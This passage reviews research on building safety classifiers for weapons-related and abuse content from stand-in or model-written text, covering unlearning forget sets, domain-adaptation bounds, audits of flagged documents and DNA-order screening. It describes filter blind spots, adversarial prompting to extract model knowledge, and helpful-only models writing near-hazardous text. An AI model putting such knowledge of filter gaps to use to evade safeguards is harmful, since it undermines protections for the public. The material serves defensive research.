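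Part of that gap may come from the test, because the expert set and the WMDP questions share source papers. The textbooks may therefore be somewhat better substitutes than they appear in the table.

In cybersecurity, the textbooks did better, averaging 17.3 against 15.0 for the expert set. That lead depends on one setting in which the expert set badly damaged the model's general abilities. Without it, the expert set would be slightly ahead, at 17.6 against 16.8. This is also less clearly a comparison of machine against expert, because Li and colleagues used a language model to choose the passages in their cybersecurity set.

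Zhu and colleagues ran a third test on a harmless subject, the Harry Potter novels. The textbooks scored higher than excerpts from the novels in all six settings, averaging 28.1 against 15.9. In two of the six, the published table gives the same underlying accuracies for both sets, so readers can't check those scores. The textbooks likely scored higher overall because the test covers facts, which a textbook states directly and a novel scatters through its scenes.

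These results are only indirect evidence about filters. In unlearning, the text determines which of the model's abilities training damages, and it can work without resembling anything on the web. A filter has to recognise documents that people wrote and distinguish them from harmless documents on similar subjects. Zhu and colleagues used general encyclopedia text as the contrast, with no hard negatives. Their experiments are therefore evidence about how well a model can cover a subject, but not about how many legitimate biology papers a filter trained on its text would discard.

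### Variety and drift

A generator asked for the same thing many times tends to repeat itself. Zhu and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which compares the wording of each text in a set with the wording of the others. A score near 1 means that the texts are close copies. They removed the steps of their method one at a time:

| Version | Self-BLEU, biosecurity | Utility, biosecurity | Self-BLEU, cybersecurity | Utility, cybersecurity |
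|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| No bullet points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| No bullet points or reading levels | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| Subject name only | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

Every step added variety. In biosecurity, the most varied set was clearly the best, but the least varied set did better than the two in between. In cybersecurity, variety made almost no difference. Zhu and colleagues claim only that variety may help, which fits these results.

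Text can also be varied because it strays from the subject. To check, Zhu and colleagues showed two large language models pairs of samples and asked which was more relevant. In biosecurity, both models judged the textbooks more relevant than every other set, including the expert papers. Yet the expert papers worked better for unlearning in most settings. A textbook names its subject often, while a research paper may discuss one protein for pages without naming the field, so the models' relevance judgments are a poor guide to usefulness.

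Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Domains to Instances* that text from an outside generator such as GPT-4o-mini reflects that generator's knowledge, which may not match what the target model learned. In their method, BiForget, the target model writes its own forget set. It lists points about the subject, writes about each in several formats, and stops when new samples no longer add variety. A second stage uses adversarial prompts to bring out knowledge that plain requests miss.

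The BiForget paper measures drift by converting 1,000 samples into points in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, then taking the distance from the subject's name to the centre of the nearest points. On Harry Potter, BiForget's text was about 20 units closer to the subject than the earlier sets and about 0.05 more varied on the paper's scale, with half as much data.

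The 20 units are hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues measure the distance after flattening the space with t-SNE, a mapping technique that keeps neighbours together but distorts longer distances. If "nearest" means nearest to the subject's name, as it seems to, the samples furthest from it don't count at all. Text that sounds like the subject's name also scores better on this measure, as it apparently did with the relevance judges.

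Having the target model write the data suits unlearning, because unlearning can only remove what the model has already learned. A filter for training data must instead catch documents containing information the model hasn't learned yet. For a real hazard, BiForget's second stage would also mean extracting the most dangerous information in the model and saving it to a file.

### The generator's dilemma

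A model trained to refuse harmful requests will write tame examples or none, while a helpful-only model may write text that is actually hazardous. In their work on *Baszta*, Górski and colleagues had training text made up mostly of statements, but their adversarial test set consisted of commands, so they asked GPT-5, through Microsoft's cloud service, for Polish prompts written as commands. They got 340 usable prompts about crime and 272 about sexual content, with 12 refusals in the sexual category. The service's content filter blocked all but 14 of 200 requests for prompts about self-harm.

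They wrote a program that combined verbs, targets, actions and contexts into grammatical commands, and took 200 prompts from it instead of trying to bypass the block. Sending about 2,900 requests and keeping the 200 that got through would also have produced 200 prompts, but only ones that an existing filter classed as mild. A new filter trained on them would have had no examples of what the old one blocks.

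Templates avoid the dilemma because the builder chooses every word, but they produce less varied text. Synthetic prompts, which include the template output, make up about 40% of *Baszta*'s self-harm examples, so the classifier could learn the sentence patterns instead of the subject. Górski and colleagues credit their style-matched prompts with part of the classifier's improvement on the adversarial set. They acknowledge that they used the same set to choose their best model, which makes the improvement look larger than it is.

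The severity of the dilemma depends on what the filter classifies. *HaloGuard* and *Baszta* classify only prompts, and a request for dangerous instructions usually doesn't contain them. A filter that classifies answers or web documents needs examples of the instructions. If the generator leaves out the decisive details, the filter has the same blind spot as one trained on redacted documents.

Anthropic used helpful-only models, which only partly solved the refusal problem. Sharma and colleagues found that even these models sometimes refuse or go off topic, and that leaving such answers in the training data makes the classifier worse. The answers that did comply may have been close to real instructions. The researchers judged how much an attacker had extracted by comparison with the detail in a helpful-only model's answers. In an illustrative calculation of the danger, they assumed that someone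 with answers of that quality would complete each step of a weapons process 95% of the time, which would be an unlikely assumption to make about harmless imitations.

A small model with little knowledge of the subject is a possible compromise, since it can't write what it doesn't know. Zhu and colleagues found that textbooks written by Mistral 7B worked as well as GPT-4o-mini's or better, although Llama 3's biosecurity textbook worked less well on Llama 3 itself. The small model's confident mistakes might do little harm to a filter that learns mainly from vocabulary and form. They would matter more for a filter meant to separate workable instructions from general discussion, because the hazardous examples it trained on would not be workable.

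In the main description of their method, Sharma and colleagues check for refusals but not for accuracy, so an answer that would fail in the laboratory could enter the training set with the same label as one that would work.

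## Whether filters carry over to real hazardous text

Transfer is how well a filter's performance on stand-ins holds up on real hazardous text. At a given threshold, a filter misses some share of hazardous text and wrongly flags some share of harmless text. It transfers well if neither error rate is much higher on the real stream of documents or messages than on the stand-ins. Sometimes only one rate gets worse. For example, a filter might catch the same share of real weapons conversations as it did in testing but wrongly flag ten times the share of harmless ones.

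### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied when a classifier trained on one kind of data will work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on current users' mail and then given to a new user, who receives different mail but mostly agrees with the others about what spam is. They call the training data the source domain and the data the classifier is later used on the target domain. For a hazard filter, the stand-ins are the source and real hazardous text is the target.

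A domain consists of a distribution, meaning which texts turn up and how often, and a rule that labels each text hazardous or harmless. Let *h* be any classifier from the set that a builder's training could produce. Then:

error of *h* on real text ≤ error of *h* on stand-ins + ½*d* + λ

The error is the share of texts that *h* labels wrongly. *d* measures how easily classifiers from the set can tell stand-ins from real text. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of classifiers in the set, between how often the pair disagrees on stand-ins and how often it disagrees on real text. λ is the lowest sum of errors on stand-ins and real text that any single classifier in the set can achieve.

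The proof takes three steps. Call the classifier with the lowest total error the joint classifier.

1. If *h* is wrong about a real text, either the joint classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. So the error of *h* on real text is at most the joint classifier's error there plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By the definition of *d*, their rate of disagreement on real text is at most ½*d* higher than on stand-ins.
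3. If they disagree about a stand-in, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on stand-ins is at most the sum of their errors there.

Adding these gives the bound, because λ is the sum of the joint classifier's two errors. Suppose *h* has an error of 2% on stand-ins, ½*d* is 5% and λ is 3%. The error on real text is then at most 10% and could be much lower.

A guarantee of at most 10% error would be poor for a hazard filter, because overall error is almost useless for judging recall when hazards are rare. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, a filter that flags nothing has an error of only 0.01%, but it misses every hazardous document.

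The bound is more informative about hazardous text alone. Let the source be the hazardous stand-ins and the target be real hazardous documents, so that the correct label is always "hazardous". A classifier that flags everything then makes no mistakes on either, and λ is zero:

miss rate on real hazards ≤ miss rate on hazardous stand-ins + ½*d*′

Here *d*′ measures how easily classifiers can tell hazardous stand-ins from real hazards. If they are hard to tell apart, recall carries over.

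### What a developer can estimate

Builders can measure the error on stand-ins by holding some back from training. They can also estimate *d* without any labels. Ben-David and colleagues show how to do this for a simpler version of the measure. Train a classifier to guess whether a text is a stand-in or a real document, and then:

*d* ≈ 2 × (1 − share of stand-ins it gets wrong − share of real documents it gets wrong)

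If the classifier does no better than tossing a coin, the two shares add up to 1 and *d* is 0. If it is always right, *d* is 2, and the bound allows an error of 100%. The full bound requires a classifier from a richer set, built from the disagreements between pairs of classifiers. For a proxy corpus of journal papers and a crawl of the web, *d* would probably be close to 2, because papers are easy to recognise.

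Sampling error makes the full bound unusable as a guarantee for modern filters. Ben-David and colleagues include a term that shrinks as the samples grow and rises with the complexity of the classifier. For a linear probe that reads 1,000 numbers, this term is about 0.68 even with a million documents of each kind, which is more error than a builder could accept. The neural networks used as hazard filters are more complex, with many millions of parameters. The bound is still useful for showing what a builder would need to know.

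Plentiful web text doesn't solve the main problem either. If one web document in 10,000 is hazardous, replacing every hazardous document with something completely different would change ½*d* by at most 0.0001. An estimate of *d* from web text therefore describes harmless text. Estimating *d*′ requires samples of real hazardous text, which the builder doesn't have.

λ has the same problem. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), estimating this term usually takes at least some labelled target data. If it is too large, *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains, a classifier trained on the source can never be approximately correct on the target. Researchers often assume that λ is tiny, but *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that it can become substantial when they make the two domains look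 more alike to the classifier. Hazard filters could run into the same trouble. Rewriting journal papers as forum posts makes them harder to tell from web pages, but it leaves their labels as they were.

### Four gaps between stand-ins and real text

Stand-ins can differ from real hazardous text in style, topics, how close they come to the boundary between hazardous and harmless text, and how common they are, and each difference needs a different remedy.

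A filter trained on journal articles may later have to classify a dangerous forum thread on the same subject, written in an unfamiliar style full of abbreviations and spelling mistakes. Builders can close much of this gap without handling dangerous text by imitating the style of harmless forum threads in the training data.

A filter trained on stand-ins about viruses and bacteria may miss a dangerous document about a toxin, because the document may share few technical terms with the training set. Adding more papers on viruses won't help, however varied their style. To fix this, the filter's builder has to know that the topic is missing, and some topics are missing because the makers of the stand-ins thought them too sensitive to include.

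A filter trained with weapons-related papers as its dangerous examples and cookery pages as its safe ones has not been trained to separate similar texts on either side of the policy's boundary. For example, the policy might block a laboratory handout that gives the temperature at which a reaction works, but allow an otherwise identical handout that omits it. The filter will give both handouts nearly the same score.

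Lastly, suppose a filter learned from equal numbers of hazardous and harmless texts and gives a web page a score of 0.99. If the scores are accurate probabilities for the training mixture, and only the mixture changes in use, the true odds that the page is hazardous are:

odds in use = odds from the score × [*b* / (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

where *b* is the base rate in use and *t* is the share of hazardous texts in training. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. With *t* at one half and *b* at one in 10,000, the odds fall to about 1 to 100, so the page is almost certainly harmless. It would need a score of 0.9999 to have an even chance of being hazardous. A builder who knows the base rate can make this correction with no hazardous text at all, but for weapons-relevant text the base rate is usually a guess.

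Differences in style and coverage increase *d* and *d*′, as does a lack of close cases. Stand-ins near the boundary can also affect λ if the real policy would reverse their labels. The base rate doesn't change a filter's miss rate or false-positive rate, only the share of flagged texts that are hazardous.

### Removing a topic or judging a detail

How much these gaps matter depends on whether the filter has to recognise a topic or judge details within it. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* mostly removes a topic. Dangerous writing about pathogens shares its vocabulary with harmless papers, so the builder doesn't have to know which sentence makes a document dangerous. Stand-ins contain the features of the topic, and the main risk is that they leave a topic out.

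A filter needs details such as a quantity, a missing step or the order of the steps to separate dangerous from harmless text on the same topic. Stand-ins usually lack these details because the makers of public collections leave them out, agencies delete them, and cautious language models don't write them.

The bound shows how serious this is for a proxy corpus. Consider only documents on the dangerous topic, and suppose that one in a hundred is truly hazardous. Suppose also that the papers in the proxy corpus are a perfect sample of ordinary writing on the topic, so that nothing distinguishes them from the real documents and *d* is zero. Any classifier will then flag the same share *q* of both collections. Since every paper in the proxy corpus carries the label "hazardous", the classifier's error there is 1 − *q*. Its error on the real documents is at least *q* − 0.01, because at most one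 in a hundred deserves a flag. Therefore:

λ ≥ (1 − *q*) + (*q* − 0.01) = 0.99

No classifier can agree with both sets of labels, even with more papers or a larger model. But if the policy is to remove the whole topic, the correct label for every real document on it is also "remove", so λ is zero and the same papers are good training data.

Builders can filter out a whole topic instead of only the text with dangerous details, but in this example that removes 99 harmless documents for every dangerous one. Losses like that are tolerable in pretraining but not in a chat service, so results on stand-ins are better evidence for a filter that cleans pretraining data than for one that screens conversations.

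Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the main challenge to this argument, since they screen conversations, are trained on model-written text and flag very little real traffic. But the low flag rate shows only that they recognise harmless text, and they can judge details only to the extent that the helpful-only model included them in the training text.

Some of the detail may also be easier to learn. Instructions in many subjects include quantities, ordered steps and advice on what to do when something goes wrong, so a classifier could learn to recognise them from cookery and ordinary laboratory manuals. It could learn the topic from published papers, and flag only text that has both features. This would avoid flagging news reports, histories and policy debates, but the classifier would still flag a vaccine laboratory's manual, and it couldn't tell instructions that work from instructions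 that don't.

### Anthropic's pretraining filter

The pretraining study by Chen and colleagues shows how well a filter's score on stand-ins predicted its effect on real data. They wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they compared several kinds of classifier:

- a small language model, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned on labelled harmful and harmless text;
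- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to flag whatever broke a written constitution, with two versions of the constitution;
- a pair of models, one specialised in harmful text, which flagged a document if the specialist predicted it much better than the ordinary model did;
- FastText, a simple and very cheap classifier based on words and word pairs;
- a list of names associated with weapons, which scored a document by how densely the names appeared.

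The harmful test documents were the helpful-only model's answers to WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were the ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The prompted classifier had an F1 of 0.96, slightly ahead of the fine-tuned small model's 0.94. The comparison excluded the list of names because it covers only some of the harm.

The harmful and harmless test documents were all a model's answers to exam questions, whereas a pretraining collection contains news, computer code, forum threads and much else. The two classes also came from different exams and different versions of the model, so a classifier could have scored higher by using differences unrelated to danger. Without knowing the number of test documents, readers can't tell whether a lead of 0.02 is due to chance.

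For the pretraining collection itself, Chen and colleagues relied on the cheaper fine-tuned classifier. They tried it alone, with the list of names as a parallel check, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, filling the gaps in the filtered set with other documents so that both sets had the same number of examples. They scored each filter by how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

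relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

A score of 1 means filtering changed nothing. A good filter gives a low score on WMDP and a score near 1 on the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, where an over-strict filter would hurt performance first.

The fine-tuned classifier did about as well alone as with the list of names. Both did better than the two-step filter with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models trained on data from that filter scored slightly above 1 on WMDP. The prompted Sonnet classifier had done best in the test on stand-ins, but it made the filter worse. This result is for the two-step filter and doesn't show how the prompted classifier would have done alone.

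Besides distribution shift between the synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm is too nuanced to define in a simple prompt, and that fine-tuning did better because the model could learn from labelled examples. The second step may also have cleared documents that the first had rightly flagged. That could explain why the extra check brought no benefit, but not why the score was above 1, which may be noise.

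They chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. Filtering with it at a threshold of 0.939 lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Since guessing scores 25%, the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% relative reduction the study reports. If the 0.4 is a standard error, the true fall is probably between 1.8 and 4.0 points, or about a fifth to just under half of the advantage. Scores on prose, code, MMLU, and chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. Maths results were noisier, getting worse at some thresholds and better at others.

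The model therefore kept most of its proxy knowledge after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues removed a larger share, but they used a much stricter filter and different models. It is also hard to tell a good filter from a mediocre one when the model starts only 8.7 points above guessing.

The harmful test documents and the final measurement both used questions from WMDP, an overlap similar to the one in *Deep Ignorance*. An important difference is that the fine-tuned classifier may have been trained on model-written text. Chen and colleagues refer to the work on Constitutional Classifiers for its details, and that work used model-written training text. If theirs did too, a filter trained on imitations found enough of the right documents in a real pretraining collection to lower scores on questions written by experts. That would be evidence of transfer for expert knowledge close to weapons,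 but no one has shown the same for working instructions.

### Choosing a threshold from ordinary text

Builders can calibrate the false-positive rate without any hazardous text, because almost everything in an ordinary stream is harmless. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

share of texts flagged = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

Because recall lies between 0 and 1, *f*, the share of ordinary text that the filter flags, can only fall within a narrow range. If a filter flags 0.5% of a stream and at most one text in 10,000 is hazardous, *f* is between 0.49% and 0.50%. Builders can therefore decide what share of ordinary text they are willing to flag and set the threshold to match, as Anthropic did with WildChat.

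The sample has to resemble the text the filter sees in use, and an average can hide large differences between groups of users. The news discussions that the nuclear classifier flagged were a small part of its traffic. A builder who wants the filter to work for biologists should measure the share of biology questions it flags, even if that share hardly affects the overall rate.

A threshold high enough to avoid flagging too much ordinary text may catch few real hazards. Builders can measure recall at that threshold on stand-ins, but recall on real hazards depends on an unknown *d*′, which measures how well the filter separates those hazards from ordinary text. As partial substitutes for testing on real hazards, builders can read what the filter flags, test it on whole families of hazard left out of its training, and test the model trained on the filtered data.

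### Reading what the filter flags

Reviewers can directly estimate a filter's precision on real text by reading a sample of the documents it flagged and counting how many deserved it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a classifier to find harmful documents in a pretraining collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 check some of its ratings. Of 975 documents that the classifier rated "severe", the highest level, Claude confirmed 2.7% (about 26) and judged 61% benign.

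*Safety Pretraining* (2025) trained its classifiers on 30,000 ordinary web documents and 3,000 examples each from the message board 4chan, a research set of toxic statements, and a set of toxic comments. Its results therefore aren't evidence about filters built on weapons-related stand-ins. The classifiers rate text from 0 to 5 for general unsuitability, which covers swearing, insults, bad financial advice and graphic violence. Weapons are at most a small part of that.

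The audit still illustrates the method and its problems. The 9,000 added toxic texts made up nearly a quarter of the training set, while the classifier put only 1.0% of the pretraining documents in its top level. The makers also gave errors on unsafe examples up to 100 times the usual weight, because they preferred false alarms to misses. These choices predictably led to many false alarms, typically on domain-ownership lookups, search-engine spam, source code and safety data sheets. A safety data sheet lists a chemical's dangers for the people who handle it, so a filter for chemical hazards could easily make the same mistake.

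Minder and colleagues used the flags to choose which documents should receive a short comment written in the voice of a well-behaved assistant. They accepted the low precision because a false alarm would, at worst, add an unnecessary comment to a harmless page.

The 2.7% figure also partly reflects how often two language models agree, because GPT-4o-mini labelled the web documents used to train the classifier and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flags. Models can disagree widely. In one example from *Safety Pretraining*, Llama 3.1 8B rated an article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5 for danger because it opened with a joke about the sun destroying the earth, while GPT-4o called the article safe and innovative. Auditing a weapons filter would require the same scarce experts as labelling its training data.

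An audit of flagged documents can't reveal what the filter missed. Minder and colleagues say so themselves, because they checked only documents with a rating of 3 or more. In a further sample of 1,000 documents rated 3 or 4, Claude found 3 severe ones. The classifier gave about 3.7% of the collection those ratings and 1.0% a rating of 5. If the samples are representative, the severe documents among them make up:

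0.010 × 0.027 + 0.037 × 0.003 ≈ 0.00038

The audit found the equivalent of 38 severe documents for every 100,000 in the collection, all rated 3 or higher. Nobody audited the 95,300 per 100,000 that were rated below 3. If one in a thousand of those were severe, there would be 95 more severe documents, and the classifier would have caught fewer than 30% of the total. The audit results would have been the same, because the audit didn't cover those documents.

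Builders can check whether a filter misses real hazardous text by reading a random sample of the documents it passed. If a sample of 3,000 contains no hazards, the rate among passed documents is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 documents, which is too many for a few experts to read, though a language model could read them. Sampling mostly from just below the threshold finds more errors per document read, but it can miss hazards on topics the stand-ins never covered, because the filter may give those documents some of its lowest scores.

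### Leaving out whole families of hazard

Most test sets come from the same collection as the training set, so they can't show how a filter handles an unfamiliar hazard. A builder can check this by leaving one family of hazards out of training and testing on it. Hasan (2026) did this in *CRC-Screen* for orders of synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA compare each requested sequence with lists of known hazards, which works poorly for hazards from unlisted families.

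Hasan took 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database. Ten groups of venomous animals each had at least five toxins in the sample. For each group in turn, Hasan held out its toxins, used 70% of the remaining proteins for training and 30% to set the threshold, and tested on the held-out toxins and some harmless proteins.

The screener combines three scores: the overlap between a protein's sequence and those of known toxins, the average hazard rating from five language models that read the protein's database entry, and the similarity between the text of that entry and the entries of known toxins. Hasan recalculated the sequence and text similarity scores in each round using only the training toxins, so that the toxins in the test group would not count as known hazards when the screener scored them.

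The threshold comes from a method called conformal risk control. If α is the highest acceptable miss rate, the builder chooses the highest threshold at which:

(hazards missed in the calibration set + 1) / (hazards in the calibration set + 1) ≤ α

Hasan set α at 5% and had between 51 and 58 calibration hazards in each round, so the threshold could miss at most one of them. If future hazards are drawn the same way as the calibration hazards, the expected miss rate is at most 5%. Because the threshold rule counts one extra miss, α can't go below 1.8% with about 55 hazards, and an α of 0.1% needs at least 999.

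A left-out family is not drawn in the same way, so Hasan added a penalty for the difference between the scores in the calibration and test sets. Like ½*d*, the penalty is the largest difference between the probabilities that two collections assign to the same event. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, which raises the promised ceiling on the miss rate from 5% to between 24% and 49%. Hasan acknowledges that the method for estimating the penalty is coarse and doesn't give an upper limit, so even these ceilings aren't strict guarantees. A company couldn't calculate the penalty for a truly new hazard without examples of it.

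The screener made far fewer errors than its ceiling allowed. It missed none of the 138 toxins across the ten rounds and wrongly flagged one harmless protein in 276 checks. The evidence for any single group is limited, though. The smallest group had five toxins, and catching all five is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%.

To keep the miss rate within the target for unfamiliar families, a filter using sequence overlap alone needed a threshold so low that it flagged every harmless protein. A builder can reach any recall target by lowering the threshold, so a low miss rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

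Several features made the test easier than real screening. The language models were given each protein's database keywords, which include the hazard label, so the answer was in their input unless Hasan removed that keyword first. A newly designed protein would have no database entry. The panel's instructions also named some well-known toxins as examples, and Hasan notes that these might belong to the group being tested. Four of the ten groups are snakes and three are spiders, so leaving one group out usually left close relatives in. One protein in three was hazardous, compared with far fewer than one in a hundred real orders.

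Builders of text filters could run the same test by removing every paper on one topic from a proxy corpus, along with the papers' rewrites and any keywords taken from them, then rebuilding the filter and counting how many of the removed papers it catches. For the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance*, this would give a measured rate to replace the earlier assumption that the list catches only 8.4% of hazardous documents outside its topics. The test measures only the coverage gap. The removed papers are labeled by topic, like the rest, so a high score wouldn't show that the filter can separate dangerous details from harmless ones.

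### Testing the trained model, and using a few real documents

Builders of a pretraining filter can evaluate it without document labels by testing what a model learned from the filtered data, as Chen and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues did. The model's score reflects the filter's misses as well as its catches, because a missed document that teaches the answer to a test question can raise it. This method also uses the real training data rather than a test set. But it requires training at least two models, doesn't work for conversation filters, and detects only the knowledge that the questions cover.

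Testing a filter on a small number of real hazardous documents would show more than testing it on any of these substitutes, and the developer wouldn't have to see the documents. An agency that holds such documents could run the filter on them and report only how many it missed. If the filter catches all of 59 documents, its miss rate on that kind of document is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% takes 299 documents without a miss. The agency would need to choose the documents without regard to how easy they are to recognise.

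A developer who could train on such documents would have to decide how much weight to give them against the far more numerous stand-ins. Ben-David and colleagues analysed this choice. Let the classifier minimise:

α × error on real examples + (1 − α) × error on stand-ins

Here α is the weight on the real examples, between 0 and 1. On the full populations of texts, this weighted error differs from the true error on real text by at most (1 − α)(½*d* + λ). Raising α therefore reduces the effect of *d* and λ, neither of which the builder can measure well. But if α is too high, the classifier depends on a handful of documents and their accidental features. In their experiment with product reviews and other opinion text, intermediate weights did better than using only one kind of data or counting every example equally. A document used for training can't also be used for testing, so an agency with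 59 suitable files would have to choose between using them to improve the filter and using them to measure how good it is.

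## Whether stand-ins reduce the risk of handling dangerous material

Builders accept that a filter trained on stand-ins may work less well on real hazardous text, largely because stand-ins seem safer to handle. How much safer they are depends on the risk, the kind of stand-in, and what the builder would otherwise have done. Much of the evidence comes from work on detecting child sexual abuse imagery. Possessing the real material is a crime, and researchers have spent more than a decade building detectors without holding it.

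### The parts of handling risk

Staff exposure is the harm or temptation that comes from seeing the material. An employee who labels weapons documents may learn something dangerous, and police officers who label abuse imagery risk their mental health. In *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) cite a mental health crisis in abuse investigation units as a reason not to ask officers for more labels.

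Theft and leaks become more likely with every copy and every recipient. What a thief gains depends partly on how well someone has sorted the collection, because a sorted set saves the work of searching. If a filter has recall *r* and flags a share *F* of all documents, then:

richness of the flagged pile compared with the original collection = *r* / *F*

The filter in the first section's worked example had 95% recall and flagged about 1% of documents. Although 99 in every 100 flagged documents were harmless, hazardous documents were about 94 times more common among them than in the original collection. A filter too imprecise to run a chat service could therefore still greatly reduce how much a wrongdoer would have to read to find dangerous material.

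Researchers can be legally liable for possessing or sharing dangerous material, and sometimes for the methods they use to study it. Secrecy and export rules cover some weapons information. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse material, notes that researchers may put themselves at risk merely by seeking out models trained on abuse imagery. Current tests for whether a model learned from such images rely on prompting the model for them, which violates US law.

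The last part is the creation of new dangerous text, which increases the total amount. The other parts concern who can access material that already exists.

Publishing a stand-in changes the calculation, because disclosure is then certain. Suppose a guarded collection of real material has a chance *q* of leaking and a leak would do harm *H*, while the published stand-in does harm *h*. Considering disclosure alone, publishing is safer only if:

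*h* < *qH*

If the guarded collection has a 2% chance of leaking, the stand-in must be less than one-fiftieth as harmful to reduce the risk. A set of journal papers may well meet that condition, but nobody has good enough estimates of the harm from either collection to check.

### The argument for stand-ins

The case that stand-ins make the work safer has four premises:

1. A stand-in tells a wrongdoer less than the real material would.
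2. Using it removes the need for real material at every stage of building a filter.
3. Nobody can rebuild the missing part from it.
4. Making it creates no new hazard.

None of the four is true of every kind of stand-in. If they all were, a builder who switched from real material to a stand-in would lower every part of handling risk.

### What a stand-in tells a wrongdoer

A stand-in on a different subject, such as medical text, contains no information about weapons. Redacted documents contain less dangerous information than the originals, and an indicator list contains even less, though it shows readers which signs an agency considers important.

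Published papers are already available in libraries, so any added risk comes from selecting them. Li and colleagues consulted outside biosecurity experts on topics for the WMDP questions, and chose areas they thought unlikely to add significant risk if disclosed. They relied on expert judgement and report no measurements to support it.

The WMDP project handled its papers more cautiously than its questions. The questions have been open to anyone since 2024. Two of the download links came with a password, but the project's notes, as mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, print it next to both links, so it was probably there to keep automated crawlers out. To get the biology papers in the forget set, researchers had to fill in a form from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, titled *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. Applicants gave their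 name, email address and affiliations, listed every collaborator who might have access, and agreed not to pass the data on. The form told them to write in if the data had not arrived within 24 hours, which left little time to check who they were.

The biology forget set now also appears in CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Hugging Face lets owners approve each download, so the papers may not be open to everyone even though the set is listed.

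Restricting a collection of public papers can still be worthwhile. Specialists picked these 24,453 papers for their closeness to a hazard, so the collection saves search time even if every paper is free to read. It is also a ready-made training set, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models recovered some of their missing knowledge when trained on it. That result is the closest thing to a measurement of what the collection reveals, but it measures what a language model learns about a benchmark, and a person planning harm may gain much more or much less.

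Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, released their synthetic textbooks openly, including the ones on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anyone with an account could have asked the same commercial model for similar chapters, so the release probably disclosed little. But the textbooks cover the same subjects as the restricted papers, at levels up to a PhD, and they are easier to read. Neither group appears to have published a test of how much its material would help an attacker, so the groups' different choices seem to reflect how cautious each was more than any known difference in danger.

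Near-hazard text from a helpful-only model is the hardest case, because the closer it is to real instructions, the more useful it is both for training the filter and for causing harm.

### Where builders still need real material

Work on abuse imagery is the clearest test of whether stand-ins can replace real material at every stage, because researchers have no easier legal option. They split the problem into lawful parts, such as estimating age, recognising adult content or classifying rooms, and train a model on each part using public images. Coelho and colleagues call these parts proxy tasks and add that a good one should also copy the real task's working conditions, including few labelled examples, limited computing power and differences between public images and the real material.

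Their protocol has five steps. Researchers first learn about the real data from police partners, without seeing it. Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing without Looking*, had developed a method for drawing insights from abuse datasets that remain solely with law enforcement. Researchers then define the proxy task and a public benchmark for it, test existing models on the benchmark, and design a better one. Only the finished model is tested on real images, on police premises, and the results inform the next round.

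Coelho and colleagues tried the protocol on classifying indoor scenes. Their model compares a new image with five labelled examples of each kind of room, so it needs no training on the real images. It was right 73.5% of the time on public photographs of eight kinds of room. A Brazilian Federal Police agent then labelled 374 images from a police collection, covering six of the eight kinds. Accuracy fell to 63.4% on these images, with the five examples also taken from the police collection. When the examples came from public photographs instead, accuracy on the police images was 43.4%, averaged so that each kind of room counted equally, compared with 69.3% overall accuracy on public images.

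A few real examples therefore seem to have made a large difference, and the police could supply them without any image leaving the building. The two results on police images use different measures, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The officers also noticed that the public photographs showed tidy, magazine-like rooms, a bias that the researchers could not have found from their benchmark alone.

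Recognising rooms did little to identify illegal images directly. On the police collection of 4,592 images, the model separated illegal and suspected images from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 53.4%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each class labelled correctly, so guessing scores 50%.) It reached 65.4% on a separate police test set.

### Adult content as a stand-in

The Polish research institute NASK runs Dyżurnet, a hotline where the public reports illegal images. In *Detecting sexually explicit content*, Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) built classifiers with the hotline's help. These classifiers detect only whether an image is sexually explicit. A complete system would add a separate model to estimate age.

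The main test set held 7,688 images that hotline staff had labelled. The researchers ran their code remotely on an isolated server and received only aggregated results, though they could preview the lawful images. Their first model, trained on the hotline's own images, reached 89.57% accuracy on images held back from training. When they trained a model only on lawful adult content and everyday photographs, accuracy on the hotline's images fell to 70.99%.

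That second figure is worse than it looks. About 64% of the test images counted as explicit, so a program that always answered "explicit" would have scored 64%. The model trained on lawful images kept only about a quarter of the other model's advantage over that program:

(70.99 − 63.97) / (89.57 − 63.97) ≈ 27%

The same model scored 79.41% on a public test set of adult content, while the model trained on hotline images scored 74.47%, so a researcher who had only the public set would have picked the wrong model.

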